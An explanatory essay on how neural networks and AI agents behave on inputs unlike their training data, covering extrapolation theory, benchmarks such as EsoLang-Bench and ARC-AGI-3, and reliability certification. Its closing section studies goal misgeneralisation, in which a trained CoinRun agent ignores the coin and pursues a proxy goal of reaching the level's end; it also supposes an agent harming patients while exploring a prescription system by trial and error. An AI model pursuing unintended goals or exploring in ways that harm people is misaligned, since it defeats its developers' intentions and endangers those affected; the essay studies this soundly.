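Xu and colleagues prove, in the same infinite-width setting, that the network can correctly continue a straight line (or a flat plane, with several inputs) if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, or kept some inputs positive, the errors outside the data were much larger. If an input never varies in training, the data contain no evidence about its effect. The researchers suggest that accidental correlations are harmful for a similar reason, since photographs that show camels only in deserts lack some combinations of animal and background.

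A network that extrapolates linearly can also handle a non-linear problem if its architecture performs the non-linear steps. For example, an algorithm that finds the shortest path through a network of roads repeatedly adds the length of a road to the distance already travelled, which is a linear step, then takes the minimum over the alternatives, which is non-linear. When Xu and colleagues built the non-linear steps of such problems into a graph neural network, the trained parts had only linear steps to learn, and the model predicted well on graphs with sizes and distances not seen in training.

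### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If $f_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$, the usual conversion (the *softmax*) gives it the probability

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{r\neq k}e^{-(f_k(x)-f_r(x))}}$$

so only the gaps between scores matter. Suppose there are two classes and the small network above computes the gap between them. Beyond its last bend the gap is 1.5x − 1. At x = 2 the gap is 2, and the classifier is 88% confident in the first class. At x = 10 the gap is 14, and its confidence is above 99.9999%. If all the training examples lay between 0 and 2, they contain no evidence for this extra certainty. It comes entirely from extending the line.

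Hein and colleagues show that nearly every ReLU classifier does this. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond the last bend, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\,v_k\cdot x+a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for that class. Let $k$ be the class for which $v_k\cdot x$ is largest. Its lead over any other class $r$ is

$$\alpha\,(v_k-v_r)\cdot x+(a_k-a_r)$$

which grows without limit as $\alpha$ does. Every exponential in the denominator of $p_k$ therefore shrinks to zero, and the confidence tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows in the outer regions. Even then two classes can tie for the largest slope in a few exceptional directions, which is why the result holds for "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

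Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the effect farther from the training data. With a divisor of 10, the classifier in the example is as certain at x = 94 as it was at x = 10 without the division. Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, don't have this problem. Each score in such a network is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$.

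The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so an image can't be moved far along such a ray, and Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

### Drift towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, with images and text, network outputs instead tend to approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is the prediction that would minimize average training loss if the model had to ignore its input. It is the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier, and the average of the training targets for a model that predicts a number with squared error.

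The experiments used eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The new inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, blurred faces, skin images from patients in other countries, and reviews by other users. To measure the shift, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. Their score was the average probability the classifier gave to the right answer on new inputs, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly separable. As the score rose, the models' outputs moved closer to the best constant guess. This happened with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers.

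Kang and colleagues note that this measure would give a high score to a subset of the training data with one distinctive feature, though the model would probably handle that subset well. The score also can't exceed 1, so it doesn't distinguish between sets that are perfectly separable from the training data but lie at different distances from it. The review data are weaker evidence than the rest, because Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified, and classifiers tend to be less confident about their mistakes anyway.

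Measurements inside the networks suggest a mechanism. Training aligns the weights of the later layers with a small set of patterns that occur in the training data. Signals from unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so they shrink from layer to layer and the biases dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone gave an output close to the best constant guess.

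Outputs did not always move towards the constant guess. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger internal signals than ordinary images, and outputs further from the constant. In a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, blur moved the outputs towards the constant, but scattered bright and dark pixels raised the predicted ages and so moved them away from it. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

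The exceptions help explain when to expect each pattern. *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, an informal forum post, distinguishes inputs from which a model can extract no relevant information from inputs whose features are more extreme than any in training. Blur removes features, so the signal fades. Speckle added more of a feature the age model was using, and multiplying an input by a large number strengthens all its features. The proofs are also compatible, because Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit, while the mathematical analysis by Kang and colleagues keeps it within a ball of radius 1. Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim of unlimited divergence to models that predict a number and have no normalisation layers or bounds on the output. This excludes classifiers, whose probabilities can approach certainty but can't diverge.

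The constant that a model drifts towards can be a confident prediction. In the NIH X-rays, 1.2% of images carried a pneumonia label, so a classifier that was trained only on them and followed this pattern would drift towards 98.8% confidence that an unfamiliar image shows no pneumonia.

### One normalisation layer

*Layer normalisation* subtracts the average of a layer's values from each value, then divides the result by the values' standard deviation. The values (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so making the values ten times larger has no effect on later layers. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer anywhere in a network keeps the network's output bounded, however far the input is from the training data.

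The proof uses the neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$, which measures how strongly a small training step on one input changes the output at another. For an infinitely wide network trained to convergence with squared error, the output at $x$, averaged over random starting weights, is

$$\bar f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\Theta(x,x_i)$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the training data fix the coefficients $w_i$. The size of $\Theta(x,x_i)$ is at most $\sqrt{\Theta(x,x)\,\Theta(x_i,x_i)}$. Without normalisation, $\Theta(x,x)$ grows without limit as $x$ gets larger, and Ziomek and colleagues show that for some training sets the output does too. With a normalisation layer, $\Theta(x,x)$ never exceeds some constant $C$, and therefore $|\bar f(x)|\le C\sum_i|w_i|$ for every input.

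This is a good reason to expect stable outputs from real networks, but it doesn't guarantee them, because real networks have finite width and the theorem concerns an average over starting points. If every signal in a particular finite network passes through the normalisation layer, the network's output is still bounded, because the later layers only receive values of limited size, but that bound could be enormous. Ziomek and colleagues show that, even with normalisation, weights can fit the training data perfectly and still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. The bound is informative only when combined with the claim that training from ordinary random weights doesn't produce such weights.

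Their experiments with ordinary networks support this. On one-dimensional data, the predictions of networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of networks with it soon levelled off. In a more realistic test, models learned to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and then predicted it for larger ones. Normalisation raised the share of variation explained from 0.58 to about 0.60 on the small proteins and from 0.31 to 0.50 on the large ones. It also helped a model estimate age from the faces of people outside the four ethnic groups in its training data.

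### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A network's parameters start as random numbers determined by a value called the *seed*. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small ReLU networks that differed only in their seeds. There were just two training examples, in which the input 0 had the answer 0 and the input 1 had the answer 1. All the networks learned both, but they disagreed widely about the inputs in between, where many people would expect a network to be reliable. The graph of a network's output can bend anywhere between 0 and 1 without affecting the training loss, so where it bends depends on the seed. Adding a little random noise to the inputs during training spread the examples over the gap and made the networks' outputs much more alike.

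Networks trained from different seeds may agree only because they share an architecture. Rocha and colleagues trained a group of ReLU networks on a function that falls with the square of the distance from the origin. At distances beyond the training data, their error was 2.42, but the disagreement among them was only 9% as large. All of them continued the curve as a straight line in much the same direction.

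### Transformers on longer inputs

Most modern language models are *transformers*, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and use *attention* to combine information from different positions. Because each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, inputs can grow in length but not in numerical size. *Length generalisation* is the ability to do a task on longer inputs than any in training. In a typical test from *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), models learn to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and are then tested on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. Ordinary transformers struggle with this unless the input includes markers that show which digits belong together.

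In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of numbers, mostly 16 at a time. The training data came in the same order in every run, and only the initial weights varied. All the models they compared sorted perfectly at the training length, but some barely used their second attention layer and others depended on it. Deleting that layer left accuracy at 100% in the first group and reduced it to about zero in the second. On longer lists, the models that used both layers sorted almost perfectly and the others failed.

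Much of the difference seems to come from numbers that are close together. In one set-up, models sorted 32 numbers chosen from 1 to 512, so neighbours in the sorted list were about 16 apart on average. In a list of 256 numbers, they are only about 2 apart. The one-layer models already failed on short lists of consecutive numbers, but random training lists almost never look like that, so the problem didn't show up in the average accuracy. As lists got longer, their numbers were more often close enough together for the models to fail.

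Neither the simpler nor the more elaborate solution always works better on longer lists. When Gatmiry and colleagues had the models find the smallest number in a list, those that relied on one attention layer did better at longer lengths. The researchers could steer models towards either way of sorting by changing the scale of the initial weights in different layers, but they had to test the models on long lists to know which way to steer them.

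Theory only partly predicts what neural networks do on distant inputs. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) describes a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that a transformer can generalise to longer inputs if a sufficiently simple program for the task exists in RASP, a small programming language modelled on what transformers do. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of which tasks are easy or hard for transformers with the behaviour of trained models, and none explained all the results. One theory, based on a relative of RASP called C-RASP, implied that transformers would have difficulty with k-hop induction, which involves looking up what followed a symbol earlier in the text, then what followed *that* symbol, and so on. Small transformers learned this task and generalised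 to longer inputs. They also learned to tell whether most of the digits in a string are ones, which several theories ruled out, but they failed to tell whether the number of ones is odd, even on the training data.

Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. Predictions of ease are usually based on hand-constructed weights, which training may never find. Altabaa and colleagues also found that success on longer inputs depends heavily on how a model encodes token positions, and that different tasks need different encodings.

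Giving a model more steps of computation isn't a general solution either. A *looped* transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can run more steps on a longer problem. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) tested two designs on a task of following links from one fact to another. One design handled chains longer than those in training in all six configurations, and the other did so in three. On a task of repeated arithmetic with remainders, the better design succeeded for every composite divisor tested, but for only one prime, 11.

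Longer training examples are a more direct remedy. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) argues that the number of examples determines how reliably they identify the target function, while their length determines how far a model can continue it. A few long examples may therefore be more useful than many short ones. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which adding a small number of long examples greatly improved performance on long inputs. This helps where developers can obtain such examples, but it works by making long inputs more familiar to the model.

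### Exact, bounded and predictable outputs

According to Rocha and colleagues, a computation in general carries over exactly to distant inputs only if the architecture can represent the true rule and the training data cover enough of it to identify it. A ReLU network can represent the absolute value |x|, which is two straight lines that meet at zero. When trained on an interval around zero, it continues both lines with almost no error. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data cover only three of them, they contain no evidence of where the other forty-seven go.

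A model can meet these conditions for some changes to its input and not others. Rocha and colleagues also trained networks on the function that falls with the square of distance, giving them the distance from the origin instead of the coordinates. At unseen angles their error was 0.046, about the same as in training, because the angle has no effect on the distance. At unseen distances it was 4.88, twice that of the networks given coordinates. The distance was calculated exactly, but the networks had still fitted the relation between distance and answer to data. Rocha and colleagues conclude that an output is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. The size of the resulting error depends on the task. In a twenty-step calculation where each step after the first doubles the error, an error of 0.0001 at the first step grows to about 52 by the last.

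Programs that search for formulas can sometimes avoid fitted components. Given 1,200 points from sin(x² + y²), one such search recovered the formula exactly, and its answers on distant points were accurate to the limits of computer arithmetic. When sine was not among its building blocks, the search returned a wrong formula. Few tasks that people give to language models have a known formula.

An output can be predictable or bounded without being correct, and bounding it can make it wrong. When Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on points from a straight line, the networks without normalisation continued the line, while those with it levelled off, so the bounded outputs got worse farther from the training data. They accept that bounded extrapolation needn't be right, but argue that it is often safer. In their example, a controller sets the voltages of a robot arm from camera images, and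 an unusually bright image could make an unbounded network output an extreme voltage. A bounded network would avoid that, though a moderate voltage can also make the arm hit someone. Moderate errors may also be harder to catch because, as Rocha and colleagues note, a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than a number that is obviously diverging.

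## How far competence holds on unfamiliar tasks

Small networks trained on known functions show how errors arise far from the training data, but not how often large models fail on unfamiliar tasks that people care about. Image recognition has the longest record of measuring such failures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to replicate ImageNet's original test set by collecting new photographs using the same procedure. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set.

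Models trained on web-scale data later did much better on larger shifts. OpenAI trained one such model, CLIP, on 400 million captioned images from the web. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both labelled 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. On sketches of the same kinds of object, ResNet-101 scored 25.2% and CLIP 60.2%.

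CLIP may have done well on sketches because its web training data included many of them, rather than because it had learned to extrapolate from photographs. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed images from a web dataset until its closest matches to the test images were no closer than those in ImageNet's training set, then trained CLIP again. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, which counts against the idea that CLIP depends on near-copies of the test images.

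But removing the closest matches to a set of sketches leaves many other sketches in the data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed whole styles instead, so that a model trained only on natural photographs had to recognise drawings and other renditions. Much of the earlier advantage disappeared. The two results are compatible if CLIP generalises well within styles it has seen but much less well to new ones. Web-scale training would then have improved performance on the old tests mainly by making them more familiar. That is still useful to anyone whose inputs resemble something on the web.

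### Gradual decline and certification

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) argues that deep neural networks fail far more often than safety-critical industries allow, even within their limits, and that they do not break as soon as an input goes beyond those limits. They are therefore not brittle in the usual sense of working well up to some limit and then breaking. The best image classifiers of the time got more than one ImageNet picture in ten wrong on their first guess. The lowest aviation level that Lohn lists allows about one failure per thousand hours. To meet it, a system that processes ten images a second could make no more than one error in 36 million images.

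Lohn took a thousand ImageNet pictures and degraded them in ten ways, such as blur, noise, darkening and patches that hid part of the image, each at ten levels of severity. Five standard networks then classified them without retraining. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the damage increased. With one type of blur, it fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches lowered accuracy more than one large patch that covered the same share of the picture.

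Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. It got 5.2% of words wrong on clear recordings of people reading aloud, compared with 5.8% for human transcribers. On speakers with Indian accents, it got 22.9% wrong and the humans 22.2%. On recordings from noisy places, it got 21.6% wrong and the humans 11.8%. The recogniser's training data may have included similar accents and noise, so these recordings could be less unfamiliar to it than they seem.

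These curves are averages, and an average can fall smoothly even when individual cases fail abruptly. If the classifier suddenly gets each picture wrong at a different level of blur, its accuracy over a thousand pictures will still decline gradually. Lohn's results therefore show that competence does not end at the same point for all inputs, but it may still end abruptly for a particular input, at a point nobody has located.

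A single edge would make certification easier, because testers could check the system inside it and operators could keep the system there. With a slope, a certifier has to know how often the system will meet inputs at each distance from its training data and how often it fails at each distance. If $q_k$ is the share of inputs at distance level $k$ and $r_k$ is the failure rate there, the overall failure rate is

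$$\sum_k q_k\,r_k$$

Suppose 99% of a system's inputs are familiar, and it fails on one in 100,000 of them. The other 1% are far from its training data, and it fails on one in five of those. Its overall failure rate is then about one in 500. Nearly all the failures come from the unfamiliar inputs, so improving the system further on familiar ones would barely change the overall rate.

Lohn suggests that certifiers define rough levels of distance from the training data, from "in-distribution" to "very far", and set an acceptable failure rate for each. This is difficult because distance has no agreed measure, and because how quickly performance falls with distance depends on the model and the kind of change. One of Lohn's five networks, Inception, was comparatively stable against noise but did poorly when the pictures became brighter or darker. A tester who had tried only noise would have overestimated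 how well it handles changes in brightness.

### Programming in rare languages

Clearly unfamiliar tasks are harder to find for language models, because the developers of the leading models don't publish their training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses esoteric programming languages, which people invent mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a strip of memory cells and change their values. Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, and Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda programs consist entirely of functions applied to other functions, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play.

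These languages are useful for this purpose because so little code in them exists. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 684,596 projects are tagged Python, 2,028 are tagged Brainfuck and 11 are tagged Shakespeare. Model developers also have no commercial reason to add such code in post-training. All five languages are Turing-complete, meaning they can perform any computation that Python can, so researchers can pose the same problem in a familiar language and an unfamiliar one.

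The benchmark has 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A solution counts only if it passes all six tests. The top models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, Sharma and Chopra tried five strategies. All five gave the model the language's documentation. Some also added three worked examples, up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter (the program that runs the code), or further model calls to plan or criticise the work. The table gives each model's best percentage across the five strategies.

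| Model | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

A score of 1.2% is one problem out of 80, so many differences in the table are too small to matter. No model solved a problem above the easiest level. Adding worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average, which could be chance. Examples seem to help more when the new language resembles a known one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested four other languages, and according to Sharma and Chopra, examples raised accuracy in one of them, Pyth, a relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

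Sharma and Chopra attribute the 89-point gap between Python and the best esoteric score to leaving the training distribution. That probably explains part of it, but the esoteric languages are also difficult by design, as they acknowledge. A good Python programmer with a Brainfuck manual would struggle too, so the comparison with Python can't separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. Rarity also doesn't explain the order of the scores. Befunge-98 has 86 tagged projects and Whitespace has 125, yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace.

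### The same languages with tools

Within weeks, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported different results in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave the same problems in four of the languages to coding *agents*, which are models that can edit files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. An agent worked through all 80 problems of a language in one session, could run code any number of times, and had three attempts at the hidden tests for each problem. The last column gives the same agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. All figures are percentages.

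| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average of the four | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
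| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

GPT-5.4 went from 11.2% to 100% in Befunge-98 and from zero to 100% in Whitespace. Every model had scored zero in Whitespace in the earlier test, but each of the six agents did at least as well in it as in any other language. The earlier zeros were therefore due to how Sharma and Chopra ran the test as well as to what the models could do. Scores on a familiar benchmark can also be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar work. In the second table, the agents differ by 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 88.4 on the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 scores close to GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified but solves only about a ninth as many problems in the esoteric languages.

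The strongest agents often avoided writing in the unfamiliar language. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed. In Python, it could name each memory cell and reuse the arithmetic code, whereas in Brainfuck it would have had to keep track of all this itself. This made an unfamiliar task mostly familiar, much as the circle coordinates turned extrapolation of the sine curve into interpolation.

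When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, Opus 4.6 went from solving 64 Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for writing the generators, so the advantage came from working in a familiar language. Even with the ban, GPT-5.4 solved about six times as many Brainfuck problems as it had in EsoLang-Bench, where it received at most five rounds of feedback and didn't keep files from one problem to the next.

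### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games that come with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve every game. Scores depend on efficiency as well as success, and a model gets 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than the median for people who completed it. Some games are public, but the official ranking uses a semi-private set.

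Scores on that set rose quickly. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% at the release in March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best verified score in mid-July at 7.8%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% later that month, according to ARC Prize's page on the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

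All these results use what ARC Prize now calls its Standard *harness*. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Under a different harness, Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already given the reason for the difference in July. In the official test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest material with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

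OpenAI had an interest in this result because it sells the software that provides these features, but ARC Prize then measured a similar effect itself. Its Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own memory features, raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the maximum reasoning setting and from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning switched off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

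The gap in scores between harnesses is evidence about robustness. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so under the Standard harness the working conditions were unfamiliar as well as the game. ARC Prize maintains that this harness provides everything needed to solve each game, and that a future general intelligence should succeed with it. Astra did very well on new games under the conditions it was trained for, but lost more than a third of its score when those conditions changed.

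It is harder to judge how much the rise since March shows about extrapolation. The test games are not public, so Astra probably had not memorised their solutions. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which it could not have done by trying moves at random. But all the games share a format, and developers have had public examples of it since March. OpenAI has not published Astra's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it was trained on many similar games. If it was, part of the improvement would come from wider training coverage, as with CLIP and sketches.

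The rise is also between different models, so it doesn't measure how robust any one of them is. Claude Opus 4.6 was already a strong programmer when it failed almost completely at games that ordinary people can solve. Astra's later success is a good reason not to predict that any particular kind of unfamiliar task will stay beyond AI, but it gives no assurance to someone using today's model who doesn't know which unfamiliar tasks it will fail.

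### Whether tools and search are a general remedy

In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that adjusting a model can never be enough, and that agents can handle inputs that no practical adjustment would cover. They write $\Theta$ for the parameter settings that developers could reach by any practical adjustment, and define the reachable inputs for an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ as

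$$R_\varepsilon(\Theta)=\{x:\ \text{some }\theta'\in\Theta\text{ gives expected loss at most }\varepsilon\text{ on }x\}$$

Inputs outside this set lie beyond the "parameter coverage ceiling". One example is a question about yesterday's news, because neither the old parameters nor the question itself contains the answer. Another is exact multiplication of twenty-digit numbers, which they think networks can't do precisely enough. A system that can search the web or use a calculator reaches these inputs too, so its reachable set is

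$$R^{\text{agent}}_\varepsilon=R_\varepsilon(\Theta)\cup R^{\text{tools}}_\varepsilon$$

where the last set contains every input for which *some* sequence of tool uses, with or without the model, would succeed.

The example of yesterday's news is convincing, but the formal result adds little to it. For any single input with a definite answer, some parameters make the network always output that answer, so if $\Theta$ contained all possible parameters there would be no ceiling. Whether there is one therefore depends on which adjustments count as practical, which Wang and colleagues deliberately don't define precisely. They also admit that the second formula is true by definition, since adding tools can't make the set of reachable inputs smaller.

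The formula doesn't account for whether an agent will find the right sequence of tool uses. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 both had unlimited use of a Brainfuck interpreter, but Haiku solved 5% of the problems and GPT-5.4 solved 98.8%. Sharma and colleagues tried to close such gaps by giving the weaker agents written advice to build generators, test them and reuse the parts, but this hardly helped. A small library of working Python code for building generators, without any solutions, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 Brainfuck problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku only from 4 to 7. Allowing more runs of the interpreter also helped the stronger agents but made little difference to the weakest. Tools extended the competence an agent already had, and Haiku apparently had too little of the relevant kind.

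Wang and colleagues require more of an agent than access to tools. It must diagnose how an input is unfamiliar, choose among different responses, act on something outside itself, and check the result, trying again if the check fails. At least one of the possible responses must be to update the model's parameters. The coding agents and game players described here don't meet this last requirement, because their parameters stayed fixed and they adapted only through notes, code and working memory. This supports the practical part of the argument, since even a partial version of the proposal can be very effective.

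The checking step seems to account for much of the success. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what it observed. Zeng and colleagues built their whole system around this method. Their model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against past moves and then uses it to plan. They report 99% on the public games for a combination of two Claude models and 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure has been independently verified, and both are somewhat inflated because they reran games with low scores and counted the better result. Strands Agents, an open-source agent toolkit, likewise claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness. The method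 does not seem to require a very large model, since ARC Prize (2026) gave first place in its open-source competition to a small one that plays by writing and running Python.

In all these cases the agent can quickly find out that it is wrong, because an interpreter reports an error or a game piece doesn't move as its program predicted. Many unfamiliar situations offer no such check. Wang and colleagues give the example of a clinician who asks about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients. An agent could look up the drug's published trials, but if none included such patients, there would be no relevant results to retrieve and no safe way to test an answer. Tools also bring new options and longer runs, which can themselves lead an agent into unfamiliar situations.

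### Average success and rare failures

For the strongest agents, this evidence supports the most modest claim in the opening section, that a system does well on average on a particular distribution of new situations. Two such distributions are short programming problems in four rare languages and the games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't treat Astra's score as proof of general intelligence.

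The evidence that severe failures are rare is much weaker. These agents learned largely by trial and error, and their mistakes carried only small penalties. A wrong answer in the programming test used up one of an agent's three attempts, and a wasted move in a game lowered its score slightly. An assistant that explored a hospital's prescription system in the same way might harm patients while learning the rules, and neither benchmark would distinguish it from one that explored more carefully.

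The samples are also too small to show that failures of any kind are rare. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems in Befunge-98, but Sharma and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for this result includes failure rates of up to 4.6%. The strictest per-use level that Lohn lists for safety-critical systems is one failure in 10,000 uses. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure, all drawn from the conditions in which the system will be used. No number of trials would establish the strongest claim, that a system will never fail in a given set of situations, since even Go programs that play far better than any person have lost to simple strategies that ordinary games never revealed.

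## How learned goals and safety training behave in unfamiliar conditions

In a directed failure, an agent keeps its skills when conditions change but no longer pursues the intended goal. Developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. If pursuing either of two goals would earn the same reward in every training situation, the rewards can't determine which goal the agent will pursue elsewhere.

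### A coin in the wrong place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't memorise a route and had to learn to handle new obstacles. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

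Counting successes could easily have hidden this, because an agent that only runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent passed the coin and then kept jumping up and down at the right-hand end without going back.

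Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just running right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Their training method also produces a *critic*, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest at the wall and about the same whether or not a coin was visible. A single training process had therefore produced two different substitutes for the intended goal, running right in the agent's behavior and reaching the wall in the critic's estimates.

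Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for distinguishing this kind of directed failure from incompetence. It compares two explanations of a sequence of actions $\tau$. Either the system is an agent pursuing some goal $R$, or it is a "device" following some fixed rule $d$ that aims at nothing. With prior probabilities $\eta$ for the possible goals and rules, the two explanations give the sequence the probabilities

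$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system gets low reward in a new situation and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, the probability of its behaviour if it is an agent pursuing a goal, is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, the probability if it is a device that maps inputs to outputs without a goal. In a small grid maze, a system that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that got stuck when its starting position changed had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in settings much larger than the maze, so calling a language model's failure "directed" is usually a matter of judgement.

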